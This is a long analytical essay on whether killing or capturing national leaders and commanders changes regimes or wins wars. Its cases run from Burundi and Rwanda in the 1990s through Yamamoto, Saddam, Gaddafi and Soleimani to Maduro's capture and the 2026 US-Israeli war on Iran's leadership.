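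Burundi had the same mix of Hutu and Tutsi as Rwanda and lost its president in the same crash, yet the following weeks were much calmer there. The speaker of its parliament, Sylvestre Ntibantunganya, took over, and he and the army's leaders appealed to the public for calm. But six months earlier, in October 1993, soldiers had killed Burundi's first Hutu president, Melchior Ndadaye, along with the speaker and deputy speaker, who were next in line. Tens of thousands of people died in the violence that followed, and the country had no new president until February 1994.

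Burundi probably benefited in April because a successor had survived and the army accepted him. However, the country's civil war had already started, and it went on for more than a decade.

Poland and Rwanda both had a living prime minister when their presidents died, so having a lawful successor was not enough to ensure an orderly succession. In Poland, the soldiers obeyed the law and no armed group wanted to seize power. Rwanda was between war and peace, and its power-sharing agreement had not been fully carried out, so politicians and officers could argue about who was entitled to rule. The Presidential Guard, the strongest force in Kigali, sided with the extremists.

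### When someone survives to fill the posts

In several other cases, a bomb or crash killed many senior people but left alive someone with the power to replace them. The simplest case was an accident on February 7, 1981, when an aircraft carrying the command of the Soviet Pacific Fleet home from a meeting crashed on takeoff near Leningrad. Investigators blamed the way the crew had loaded it. About fifty people died, including the fleet's commander, Admiral Emil Spiridonov, and more than a dozen other admirals and generals. The navy transferred Vladimir Sidorov from the Baltic Fleet that same month to take command. The Pacific Fleet could not easily have replaced so many admirals from its own ranks, but the navy had three other fleets to draw on. Because the crash happened in peacetime, it shows how fast the Soviet Union could fill the posts but not how the fleet would have fought.

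On October 9, 1983, North Korean agents bombed a ceremony in Rangoon that South Korea's president, Chun Doo-hwan, was about to attend. The explosion killed 21 people, including the deputy prime minister and three other ministers. Chun was running a few minutes late and survived. He put South Korean forces on alert but did not retaliate, and he had a new cabinet within about a week. The bomb also killed Kim Jae-ik, the adviser most responsible for the government's economic program. Another economist, Sakong Il, replaced him and continued much the same policies, and the economy kept growing fast.

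Iran's losses in 1981 were larger and came during a war. On June 28 a bomb at the headquarters of the ruling Islamic Republican Party killed more than seventy people, including the head of the judiciary, Mohammad Beheshti, four ministers and 27 members of parliament. According to Iranian accounts, wounded members came from the hospital so that parliament could reach a quorum. On August 30 a second bomb killed the new president, Mohammad-Ali Rajai, and his prime minister, Mohammad-Javad Bahonar. The government blamed the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an armed opposition group, and in both attacks the suspected bomber was a trusted insider. At the end of September a plane crash killed the defense minister and the acting chief of staff.

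A new prime minister took office three days after the August bombing, and Iranians elected a new president, Ali Khamenei, about a month later. The government executed thousands of its opponents. Iraq had invaded the year before, and Iranian troops broke the Iraqi siege of Abadan four weeks after the bombing, then recaptured Khorramshahr in May 1982. Iran was plainly neither paralyzed nor close to collapse, though it might have done better with its dead leaders alive. Its supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, had survived, and everyone in the government accepted his right to decide who ruled. In 2026, by contrast, Iran also lost its supreme leader.

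A bombing in Damascus on July 18, 2012, killed Syria's defense minister, Dawoud Rajiha, his deputy, Assef Shawkat, who was President Bashar al-Assad's brother-in-law, and two other senior security officials. Assad named a new defense minister the same day. Over the following days, rebels entered Aleppo and captured border crossings, and the army withdrew from several Kurdish towns in the north. The bombing may have caused these losses, but the rebels had begun an offensive in the capital three days before it. The army drove them out of most of Damascus within weeks, and Assad held power for another twelve years.

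On August 28, 2025, an Israeli air strike in Sanaa hit a cabinet meeting of the Houthis, the armed movement that rules most of Yemen's population. The strike killed the prime minister, Ahmed al-Rahawi, and about half of his ministers. The movement announced the deaths two days later and named his deputy, Muhammad Miftah, as acting prime minister. On September 7, a Houthi drone hit an airport in southern Israel.

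The Houthi cabinet mainly ran civil services, while the movement's leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, and his commanders directed the war, so when Israel killed ministers, it removed few of the people the attacks depended on. Soon afterward, the Houthis arrested a number of United Nations employees and accused them of spying. In October they announced that Israel had also killed their military chief of staff, and immediately named a successor.

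In every case except Sanaa, where a deputy prime minister moved up, a surviving authority (Chun, Khomeini, Assad or the Soviet naval command) chose or approved the replacements. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker killed both the leaders and everyone entitled to replace them. Burundi in 1993 is a closer comparison, and it took more than three months to install a new president there.

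### How much does the individual leader matter?

Famous cases may also be unusual. To measure the effect of individual leaders across many countries, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken asked in their first study, *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), whether economic growth changes when a national leader dies. Like Price in his check on militant groups, they used only deaths from natural causes or accidents, which gave them 57 leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after.

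Growth goes up and down anyway, so they needed to know whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally would. Their measure is a ratio, *J*, of the changes they observed (squared and averaged) to what ordinary fluctuations would produce. If leaders don't matter, *J* should be about 1. If they do,

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

Here *T* is the number of years on each side of the death, σ is the normal variation in annual growth, and ρ is how closely successive leaders resemble each other in quality. They wanted to estimate θ, the change in annual growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average. They found *J* = 1.312. With *T* = 5, σ = 0.06 and no resemblance between successive leaders (ρ = 0), θ is √(0.312 × 0.06² / 5), or about 0.015. A leader one standard deviation better therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot.

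Jones and Olken found the effect in autocracies, where it was about 2.1 points, but not in democracies. It was strongest where no political parties or legislature limited the autocrat. One of their clearest examples is Mozambique, where the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

Growth was about as likely to rise as to fall after a leader's death, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Killing an autocrat may therefore help the country's economy, and an attacker would find it hard to know in advance whether it would. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tried to estimate individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant.

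The 2005 study provides less evidence about sudden vacancies. Its main analysis leaves out the year of each death to exclude the turmoil of the handover, so it measures the difference between successive leaders rather than the damage from having no leader. In most of the 57 cases, only the leader died and the rest of the government remained intact. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in civil or foreign wars after these deaths, but wars are rare enough that they could easily have missed a change.

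For their second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. They compared successful attempts with failed ones, as Johnston later did with insurgencies. The comparison included only attempts in which the attacker used his weapon.

Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions. This difference fits the results on growth, since a country depends more on a ruler whom nobody can overrule. But the typical result was a different kind of government, and people living under it can still resist an attacker.

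The effect of an assassination on war depended on how much fighting there already was. Jones and Olken found that small conflicts tended to grow after a successful assassination, and they found weaker evidence that intense wars ended sooner. Rwanda in April 1994 had a shaky ceasefire and two armies ready to fight, and it looks like an extreme example of a limited conflict getting worse.

### The attempt to destroy Poland's leadership

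Germany and the Soviet Union invaded Poland in September 1939 and divided it between them. Both then set out to kill the people most likely to lead resistance. The Germans had drawn up lists of tens of thousands of names before the invasion. By the spring of 1940, their police and ethnic German militias had murdered around 50,000 teachers, priests, landowners, officials and other prominent Poles, mostly in the western areas that Germany annexed. Some estimates are considerably higher. That spring and summer, the Germans killed at least 3,500 more in central Poland. Hans Frank, the governor there, told his police that Hitler wanted them to eliminate the existing leadership class and any that emerged to replace it.

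Stalin and his colleagues approved the shooting of around 22,000 Polish prisoners of war and intellectuals, a figure that Polskie Radio also gives. The passengers on the Smolensk flight were going to honor these victims. Many of the dead were reserve officers who had been doctors, lawyers, engineers or teachers in civilian life. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, had written that the prisoners were only waiting for their release to join the struggle against Soviet rule.

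Together these operations killed at least 75,000 people, about 0.2 percent of a population of 35 million but a much larger share of its educated men. The scale was far larger than in any other case here. The killers also controlled the whole country and could keep killing for years.

Poles still organized a resistance, starting before most of the killing. On September 27, 1939, the day before Warsaw surrendered, General Michał Karaszewicz-Tokarzewski and a group of officers founded a secret military organization there. The Polish president had fled to Romania, which interned him. He used his constitutional power to name a successor, Władysław Raczkiewicz, who took office in Paris on September 30. This gave Poland a lawful government out of the occupiers' reach, and the underground could claim to act for it.

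The underground grew into something like a state. It had a civilian administration, courts, a parliament of sorts made up of the main parties, and secret schools and university courses that trained teachers, doctors and officers to replace those the Germans were killing. Its military wing, the Home Army, had more than 300,000 members by 1944. Recruiting was easier because ordinary Poles had little reason to think that obedience would protect them.

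The underground also survived the loss of more leaders. In February 1943 the Germans captured the head of its civilian administration, and on June 30 they captured Stefan Rowecki, the commander of the Home Army. Four days later Władysław Sikorski, the prime minister and commander in chief in exile, died in a plane crash at Gibraltar. All three had successors within weeks, and in August 1944 the Home Army could still launch a rising in Warsaw, which lasted 63 days before the Germans crushed it.

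Resistance was much weaker in the Soviet zone between 1939 and 1941. The Soviets deported hundreds of thousands of people east, including the families of many of the men they had shot, and their secret police infiltrated the underground in Lwów so thoroughly that members could not tell which of their commanders worked for the enemy. The infiltration probably did more to prevent coordinated action than the shootings at Katyn, since the Germans had killed even more of the educated class in their zone and still faced a national organization.

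In March 1945, with the Red Army occupying Poland, the Soviets invited the leaders of the Polish underground to talks near Warsaw, arrested them and put sixteen on trial in Moscow. Some armed groups fought on for years, but the underground state dissolved itself that summer. By then the Home Army had disbanded, the Soviets had installed a rival Polish government, and Britain and the United States were about to recognize it.

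## Has killing or capturing enemy leaders won wars between states?

Germany and the Soviet Union could kill so many prominent Poles because they already occupied the country. In most wars between states, an attacker gets a chance to kill or capture only one or two of the enemy's leaders. Whether doing so helps the attacker depends on how important those leaders are to the war.

### The shooting-down of Admiral Yamamoto

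On April 13, 1943, American codebreakers read part of a Japanese message about an inspection tour by Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. Five days later, American fighters shot down his aircraft over the island of Bougainville and killed him. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Magic and Lightning* (2006), American officers expected his death to seriously damage the Japanese war effort.

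Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had first asked his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, whether Japan could replace Yamamoto with someone better. Layton's opinion was especially valuable because he knew Japan's language and culture well, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Vengeance*. He said no, and Nimitz approved the attack. The attack could have revealed that the Americans were reading Japanese codes, so the Navy invented a story that coast-watchers had seen Yamamoto board his plane.

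Hosmer accepts that the news of Yamamoto's death lowered Japanese morale but doubts that his absence did much harm to the way Japan fought. Japan was already losing under his command. It had lost the Battle of Midway in June 1942 and abandoned Guadalcanal in February 1943. His last offensive, a series of air raids that April, did not slow the American buildup, though he died believing his pilots' exaggerated reports of success. Japan lost 66 aircraft in the raids, by Air & Space Forces Magazine's count.

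His successor, Admiral Mineichi Koga, died when his aircraft disappeared in a storm in March 1944, and Soemu Toyoda took over in May. The fleet still fought two of the largest naval battles of the war that year, in the Philippine Sea and at Leyte Gulf. It lost both, largely because the Americans by then had more ships, more aircraft and much better-trained pilots.

Yamamoto's death could not end the war because the army and the cabinet were keeping Japan in it. Yamamoto himself had been uneasy about fighting the United States. Japan fought on for almost 28 months after he died. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of air campaigns, Pape argues that Japan's leaders surrendered once they no longer believed they could hold the home islands. He attributes their loss of confidence to the naval blockade, the fall of Okinawa and the rapid collapse of the Japanese army in Manchuria. Many historians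 give more weight to the atomic bombs, but hardly any attribute the surrender to Yamamoto's death.

### Pape's case against decapitation

Pape describes three results an attacker might hope for from bombing leaders and their communications, and he considers all of them unlikely. More accommodating successors might come to power, the regime's own people or army might overthrow it, or the armed forces might stop fighting effectively once they lost touch with the capital.

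Like Hosmer, Pape stresses that leaders are hard to find and kill. When the United States invaded Panama in 1989, its troops took days to find the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, even though they were searching on the ground. This part of Pape's argument is weaker now, because American and Israeli forces have killed or captured several heads of government and senior commanders in recent years.

Pape also agrees with Hosmer that a dead leader's successor may have no wish to give in. Much of the society often shares the leader's aims, but Pape argues that governments like to present a war as one man's doing, and that dissidents encourage them by playing down his popular support. Attackers also find it hard to predict who will take over. The most detailed study of the Soviet succession written in Leonid Brezhnev's last years barely mentioned Yuri Andropov, Konstantin Chernenko or Mikhail Gorbachev,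 the next three men to rule. Pape's best-known example is weaker. Germany's leaders surrendered about a week after Hitler's suicide, with Berlin already in Soviet hands, whereas Pape writes that they fought on for weeks.

Pape doubts that bombing will provoke a revolt or a coup, because a foreign attack stirs nationalism and makes the government's opponents look like traitors. Officers usually don't attempt a coup until the war is clearly lost, as in Italy in 1943 and Germany in 1944. If they took power earlier, they might get the blame for the defeat.

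He calls paralyzing the armed forces virtually impossible. A national leader decides where to make the main effort and approves plans that others have written. Such decisions take days or weeks to carry out, so a short delay in receiving them rarely matters. A courier can carry them if they are brief, and field commanders often have permission to act without them in an emergency. Even Stalin could not direct the defense of Moscow from his office, and in the autumn of 1941 he sent Marshal Georgy Zhukov to the front to find out what was happening and give orders there.

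Pape concludes that governments usually give in when they stop believing that their military strategy can work. He calls this denial, and thinks an attacker achieves it mainly by destroying troops in the field. The reasoning is persuasive, but he had little evidence to test it on, because only one of the campaigns he examined closely, the 1991 war against Iraq, relied on decapitation. He has also softened his view of decapitation. Johnston quotes him as writing that eliminating enemy leaders in bombing campaigns between states "has never been effective", but in *Hammer and Anvil* (2022) Pape wrote that it rarely wins concessions unless the attacker also uses stronger means.

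### Hosmer's cases and the advocates' reply

Hosmer reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of operations, including coups, rebellions and invasions. The only American-backed coups that succeeded were against two weak governments with little support from their own armies, Mohammad Mossadegh's in Iran in 1953 and Ngo Dinh Diem's in South Vietnam in 1963. Only invasion worked consistently. In Grenada, Panama and Haiti, American troops removed the rulers and disbanded the forces that had kept them in power, so nobody could simply continue the old policy.

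Hosmer also found that leaders seemed to fear invasion more than assassination. A ruler may expect good bodyguards to protect him from a bomb but not from an army. At the end of the Gulf War in 1991, Saddam Hussein immediately accepted all of the coalition's ceasefire terms, apparently because he thought its troops might march on Baghdad. Hosmer finished his research before the United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. Both invasions overthrew the government within weeks but led to years of insurgency, so he now seems to have been too confident in the lasting effects of invasion.

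Warden, the Air Force colonel who modeled the enemy as five rings, made the best argument for targeting leaders. In a passage that Pape quotes, he points out that only a country's command structure can make concessions, so an attacker who wants them must replace the people in it or change their minds. According to Venable, Warden replied to Pape in 1997 that many conflicts are about more than territory. If a war comes from one ruler's ambitions, destroying his army may be a slow and costly way to end it.

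The death of Empress Elizabeth of Russia during the Seven Years' War supports him. She died of natural causes in January 1762, when her armies had Prussia close to defeat. Her successor, Peter III, who admired Frederick the Great of Prussia, made peace within months and returned the land Russia had conquered. Jones and Olken's weaker evidence that intense wars end sooner after an assassination is consistent with this. But Frederick was extremely lucky in Elizabeth's successor, and Nimitz's question to Layton shows how much an attacker needs to know before expecting the same result.

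### Attacks on Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi

Pape considered Iraq in 1991 an ideal place to try decapitation because Saddam was unpopular and the country had a long history of coups. In *Bombing to Win*, he counts coalition attacks on more than 44 leadership sites and 156 command and communications sites. Saddam survived and kept enough control to crush large uprisings that March. The coalition won by attacking his army in and around Kuwait. Pape estimates that air strikes killed more than 30,000 Iraqi soldiers and persuaded another 100,000 to desert, though other estimates of the dead are much lower.

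*When Diplomacy Gives Way to the Dagger and the Vial* (Frey, 2003) reports that the United States began its second war against Iraq in March 2003 by firing missiles at a house in southern Baghdad because Saddam might be inside. Saddam survived. American aircraft made about fifty strikes on senior Iraqi leaders during the invasion but killed none of their targets. The regime fell when ground troops entered Baghdad in April. In *The True Worth of Air Power* (2004), Pape took this as further evidence that decapitation alone doesn't work.

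American soldiers caught Saddam that December, but the insurgency continued, and more American troops died in Iraq in 2004 than in 2003. Few insurgents depended on his orders. They had their own reasons to fight, including the occupation and the loss of their jobs when the Americans dissolved the Iraqi army.

In April 1986 the United States nearly killed Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, in an air raid meant to make him stop sponsoring terrorist attacks. Hosmer describes him as badly shaken in the following months, traveling around the country and never sleeping in the same place two nights in a row. Attacks on Americans abroad increased sharply at first, but the number of incidents linked to Libya then fell from 19 in 1986 to 6 in each of the next two years. Fear of another raid probably explains only part of the decline, because European governments had also made attacks harder to organize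 by cutting the number of Libyan diplomats in their countries. Gaddafi had become more careful, but he had not given up terrorism. In December 1988 a bomb planted by a Libyan intelligence officer destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

Muammar Gaddafi had already lost most of Libya by the time he died in 2011. NATO aircraft had been bombing his forces since March, and Libyan rebels took Tripoli, the capital, in August. On October 20, NATO aircraft hit his convoy as he fled the city of Sirte, and rebels captured and killed him. His death ended what remained of the loyalist war effort, and NATO ended its campaign eleven days later. Gaddafi left few institutions that could function without him. Rival militias kept their weapons, and another civil war began in 2014.

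### Two strikes that killed their targets

Russia and the United States gained little from killing their targets in Chechnya in 1996 and Iraq in 2020, so advocates of decapitation could blame only some of these failures on missed targets.

Dzhokhar Dudayev was the president of Chechnya, which had broken away from Russia and had its own government and army. A Russian missile killed him on April 21, 1996, after many failed attempts. In *Killing an enemy leader often escalates conflict and chaos* (2026), Pape presents Dudayev's death as the most instructive warning about decapitation, arguing that it made him a martyr and shifted power to commanders less willing to negotiate.

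According to Hosmer, the Chechens accepted Dudayev's vice president, Zelimkhan Yandarbiyev, as their new leader, and Dudayev's death may have helped peace talks begin before Russia's presidential election that summer. In July the Russians broke the truce by bombing a village where the Chechen leaders were meeting. The leaders escaped, and their fighters retook Grozny, the capital, in August. Russia then agreed to withdraw all its troops. Killing Dudayev failed to defeat Chechnya, but it is harder to show that his death made the war worse, since the war ended four months later and the next one didn't begin until 1999.

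Qassem Soleimani commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that arms and advises its allies abroad. An American drone killed him in Baghdad on January 3, 2020, and Iran's supreme leader appointed Soleimani's deputy, Esmail Qaani, to replace him the same day. Five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. More than a hundred of the troops suffered brain injuries, but none died.

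Soleimani had spent two decades getting to know militia leaders in Iraq, Syria and Lebanon, and Qaani seems to have had less influence over them. Iran kept arming the militias anyway, and they kept attacking American forces. Neither Iran nor the United States wanted a full-scale war in 2020, so Iran never had to replace Soleimani during one.

### Russia's attempt to seize Kyiv

On February 24, 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian airborne troops landed by helicopter at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv. They apparently meant to open it for aircraft carrying reinforcements, who would join armored columns from Belarus, take the capital and remove President Volodymyr Zelensky's government. Ukrainian forces counterattacked and kept the transport aircraft from landing. Zelensky refused to leave, and the next evening he posted a video of himself and his senior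 officials on a street in Kyiv. By early April the Russians had withdrawn from around the city.

Nobody knows how well Ukraine would have fought without Zelensky. His decision to stay probably encouraged volunteers and made foreign governments more willing to send weapons. But Ukrainian units were already fighting when he posted the video, many of them far from Kyiv.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan gives a rough idea of what success might have brought Russia. In December 1979, Soviet troops killed the Afghan ruler, Hafizullah Amin, in his palace, and Moscow immediately replaced him with Babrak Karmal. Karmal's government cooperated with Moscow but had little authority over much of the country, and the Soviet army fought an insurgency for nine years before it left.

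### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

The strongest counterexample to Pape is the American capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. By the end of 2025 the United States had assembled a large naval and air force in the Caribbean and begun to seize tankers carrying Venezuelan oil. Early on January 3, 2026, American aircraft struck targets in and around Caracas while special forces seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. The operation killed dozens of people, including 32 Cuban military and security personnel by Cuba's count. Two days later the couple pleaded not guilty to drug-trafficking charges in New York. Their trial should begin in June 2027, according to *Delcy Rodríguez se pronuncia sobre la situación en torno a las elecciones* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Mundo.

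The Americans left the rest of the government in place. Vice President Delcy Rodríguez became acting president, and the army, courts, legislature and ruling party continued to function. At first she denounced the operation and insisted that Maduro was still president, but within days she offered to cooperate with Washington. President Donald Trump had said he was ready to order a second, much larger attack, and had warned that she might fare worse than Maduro if she didn't do what he considered right.

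Policy then changed a good deal. In February the National Assembly unanimously passed an amnesty law. According to government figures in Crónica's *Delcy Rodríguez presenta agenda de reformas para Venezuela* (2026), almost 9,000 people have benefited from the law, and the authorities have released more than 1,000 prisoners under it and other reviews. Últimas Noticias' *Delcy Rodríguez* reported that in September Rodríguez appeared beside the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, to praise new energy agreements and ask for an end to sanctions.

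In a speech in October, Rodríguez acknowledged that some people think she has conceded too much, but said that Venezuelans make the decisions, according to la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026). Jon Lee Anderson of *The New Yorker* is skeptical and writes that "everyone knows" the Americans in Caracas are running the country, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela’s Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026).

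The United States has not gotten everything it says it wants. Rodríguez has promised elections but has not set a date, and when Anderson suggested she would now have to run, she replied, "I don't know." MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that the State Department expects her to leave the presidency in 2027. She has also rejected Trump's idea of making Venezuela the 51st American state. Ten months after the raid, the people who had governed with Maduro were still in office, so the United States had changed the government's policies much more than its membership.

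Even so, the result fits poorly with Pape's argument. American forces removed a well-guarded president in one night, and a successor from his own government met many of their demands. They didn't need a long bombing campaign, a ground war or an occupation. Yeganeh, in *Why Decapitation Doesn’t Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026), applies Pape's reasoning to Iran but accepts Venezuela as a case in which a successor gave in.

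Pape could reply that he was writing about air power, whereas the Americans sent soldiers to Maduro's residence. They could also threaten Rodríguez with much more than another raid, including an invasion and control of her country's oil exports. Pape's idea of denial may explain part of her decision too, because Venezuela's armed forces had just failed to protect the president in the capital and she had little reason to think they would do better next time. But these points don't fully explain her decision, because the warships and tanker seizures had put pressure on Maduro for months without getting him to leave or give in, while Rodríguez changed course within days of his capture.

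### Why Rodríguez could give in

Rodríguez could give the Americans what they wanted because officials still carried out her decisions, including those to free prisoners and change oil policy. If the attack had killed the whole cabinet or split the army, the Americans might have had nobody to bargain with. Before the raid, American officials had reportedly concluded that members of Maduro's government were better placed than the opposition to keep order.

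She also had good reason to believe Trump's threat. The American force that had just captured her predecessor was still offshore, and neither Russia nor China had sent troops to help. The Americans also let her stay in office while she cooperated. This mattered just as much, because a successor who expects the attacker to remove her whatever she does gains nothing by giving in.

Their immediate demands were acceptable to her and her colleagues. More oil business with the United States could bring in money, and freeing prisoners didn't require anyone in the government to give up power. If Trump had insisted on immediately installing the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, generals and officials who feared prison would have had a much stronger reason to fight.

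Maduro's unpopularity also helped. He had claimed victory in the 2024 presidential election, although tallies published by the opposition showed that he had lost heavily. Machado publicly thanked the Trump administration for removing him, la diaria reports. The raid was also over within hours, which spared Venezuelans weeks of bombing that might have turned more of them against the United States. Less than two months later, Iran lost its supreme leader and its new leaders fought on, so one government's response to losing its leader is a poor guide to another's.

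Losing a commander, losing a war and changing a policy are therefore different outcomes. Japan replaced Yamamoto and Iran replaced Soleimani, and both states kept the same aims, even if the replacements were less capable. Saddam lost his capital and Gaddafi lost most of his country before either was captured or killed. Venezuela changed its policy because Maduro's successor had both the authority and a reason to make concessions.

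## What happened when Iran lost its supreme leader and dozens of commanders in 2026?

The American raid on Caracas removed one man but left his government in place. Eight weeks later, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran by killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the heads of its armed forces. They killed many more senior officials over the following month. They hoped to destabilize the regime and destroy its missile and nuclear programs. The war is the closest recent test of what happens when an attacker removes much of a state's top leadership at once.

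### The strikes and the death toll

Khamenei had led Iran since 1989 and had the final word on war, peace and senior appointments. Williams (2026), in *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war*, reports that he died in the first hour, in a strike on a meeting of senior officials in Tehran. The first day's strikes also killed Mohammad Pakpour, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime and is separate from the regular army. They also killed Abdolrahim Mousavi, the chief of staff of the armed forces; Aziz Nasirzadeh, the defense minister; and Ali Shamkhani, a senior security adviser. The Israeli army claimed to have killed 40 senior commanders in less than a minute, according to Euronews' *All Iranian officials and commanders killed in the past nine months*.

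On March 17, Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, who had been running much of the government. The head of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia, died the same day. Israel killed the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, on March 18 and the Guards' spokesman, Ali Mohammad Naini, on March 20. By the start of April, the commander of the Guards' navy, Alireza Tangsiri, was also dead.

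On April 2, The Washington Times (2026) reported that nearly 50 senior figures had been killed since February 28. Euronews counts at least 70, but includes deaths from the twelve-day war that Israel fought against Iran in June 2025. Its dated list names 58 people, of whom 23 died in the 2025 war and 35 died in 2026, up to March 20. The totals also depend on who counts as senior, since the Euronews list includes a deputy prosecutor and several officers who worked with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

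Some early reports were wrong or doubtful. Iranian media reported Shamkhani dead in June 2025, but he later reappeared. In March 2026 they reported that former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had died, though later lists don't include him. Israel's claim of 40 deaths in a minute is hard to check because Euronews lists only seven names under February 28. It lists seven more under March 2, although Iranian media had confirmed some of those deaths by March 1.

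### What Iran learned from the 2025 war

Iran had lost many of its commanders only eight months earlier. On June 13, 2025, Israeli strikes killed Pakpour's and Mousavi's predecessors, as well as the heads of the wartime operations headquarters and the Guards' missile force. These losses delayed Iran's first retaliation, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Four days later Israel struck the new head of the operations headquarters, Ali Shadmani, and Iran announced his death on June 25.

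The delay did not last, and by June 22 Iran had reorganized enough to attack Israel every day (Fassihi, 2025, *Sheltering in a bunker, Iran's Ayatollah Ali Khamenei names potential successors*). Khamenei had stopped using electronic communications and spoke to his commanders mostly through one trusted aide. He chose replacements down the chain of command in case Israel killed more of his officers. He also gave the Assembly of Experts, the 88 clerics who appoint the supreme leader, the names of three candidates and told them to choose one quickly if he died.

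Before the next war began, Khamenei had named four layers of succession for the senior military and political posts to which he made appointments, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Who could take over for Ayatollah Ali Khamenei?* He had also authorized a small circle of allies to make decisions if he was dead or unreachable. Days before the war, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Iranian media that losing some leaders would be "not a big problem." Iranian officials who spoke anonymously described the succession plan, and they may have wanted the state to look hard to decapitate, but events after February 28 broadly fit their account.

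In August 2025, Iran also formed a Defense Council to speed up wartime decisions. Vatanka (2026) writes in *After Khamenei* that Khamenei gathered this council on February 28, 2026, in his own office, the most obvious place in the country to look for him, even though he had publicly warned that foreign agents had infiltrated his security forces. Vatanka calls the decision hubris but also wonders whether Khamenei was ready to die as a martyr. Either way, Iran repeated the mistake Poland made with the Smolensk flight by putting many of its leaders in one place.

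### The mosaic defense

The Revolutionary Guards had been preparing for years to fight without orders from Tehran. In 2003 they watched American troops overthrow Saddam Hussein's highly centralized government in three weeks. Over the next few years their strategists, led by Mohammad Ali Jafari, developed what they called a mosaic defense. After Jafari became commander of the Guards in 2007, he divided their ground forces into more than thirty provincial commands. Each had its own troops and weapons and could keep fighting if it lost contact with the capital. This is a form of pre-delegation, in which subordinates receive authority in advance to act when their superiors are dead or out of reach.

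The drawback of this design is that units that can fight alone don't necessarily fight well together, and some may attack targets that the government would rather leave alone. Jafari's planners were also thinking mainly of an invasion, in which local troops would ambush an enemy on ground they knew, but in 2026 Iran was fighting mostly with missiles and drones. To overwhelm Israel's air defenses, crews across Iran have to coordinate the timing of their launches, which is difficult without a central commander.

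### The succession

Iran had an interim leadership within hours. Article 111 of its constitution gives the supreme leader's powers to a council of three until the Assembly of Experts chooses a successor. The members were President Masoud Pezeshkian, judiciary head Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei and senior cleric Alireza Arafi. At the time, Vatanka doubted that the assembly could meet safely during a war and thought the state might fracture if the killings continued.

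The assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba on March 8, eight days after Khamenei's death. Khamenei had recommended three other men and had told followers that he didn't want the post to become hereditary. Sleiman (2026) reports in *The Militant Republic of Iran* that four veterans of the Guards, including Jafari, pressured assembly members to choose Mojtaba and threatened some of them and their families. Khamenei's preparations helped the state survive but did not let him choose its next leader.

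Iran also filled military posts quickly, though often without a formal appointment. Ahmad Vahidi led the Guards from the day Pakpour died but was not formally appointed until August 10. The Guards' navy did not get a permanent replacement for Tangsiri until July 4, more than three months after his death. Israel's defense minister had called Tangsiri the man "directly responsible" for mining and blocking the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which Gulf states ship much of their oil. Iran kept control of the strait after Tangsiri died, so even if the minister was right, Tangsiri was not indispensable.

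Decisions did become slower. Mojtaba Khamenei was injured in the strike that killed his father and has not appeared in public since. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran’s new leadership is younger, savvier, ruthless, and even more hard-line* reported in July that he was making the main strategic decisions but that intermediaries had to relay most of them, a process American and Middle Eastern officials called cumbersome. In August the Institute for the Study of War could not confirm that he had personally made the appointments issued in his name. Fear of another strike had partly isolated him, much as the 1986 raid on Libya kept Gaddafi on the move.

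Power also shifted toward the Guards. By July, nearly everyone in a high post had spent formative years in the security services or the military, while civilians such as Pezeshkian and Araghchi had lost influence. Vatanka had already noticed this shift in March, in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran’s regime*, where he considered the Guards' growing power more important than the succession. He also reported that American intelligence agencies expected the regime to stay in place, weakened but more hardline. Most of the evidence goes against President Trump's description of the new leaders as "far less radicalized."

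### Did missile fire fall because Iran lost its commanders?

Iran's fire at Israel fell sharply after the first day. The Institute for the Study of War, using Israel's warnings to its citizens, counted at least 20 missile barrages on February 28 but only four in the 24 hours ending on the afternoon of March 1, Washington time. This is a rough measure, because a barrage can contain two missiles or several dozen. The institute attributed the decline mainly to strikes on launchers and missile stores but thought the attacks on Iran's command might have contributed.

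The order of events supports the emphasis on launchers. Khamenei and the top commanders were almost certainly dead before Iran fired most of the first day's barrages, so their absence alone can't explain why fire was heavy that day and light the next, while the attackers kept destroying launchers as the hours passed. The loss of commanders had delayed Iran's first response in June 2025, but in 2026 Iran hit back hard on the first day, which suggests that its preparations had worked at least that far.

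Still, the effect of losing commanders might take a day to show. Missile crews may have fired a first round prepared in advance and then waited for orders that came late or not at all. Anonymous sources told an Iranian opposition outlet that orders were not getting through, and that some commanders and lower-ranking men had stopped reporting to their bases for fear of strikes. If that was common, the attackers were disrupting Iran's command partly by frightening people they had not hit.

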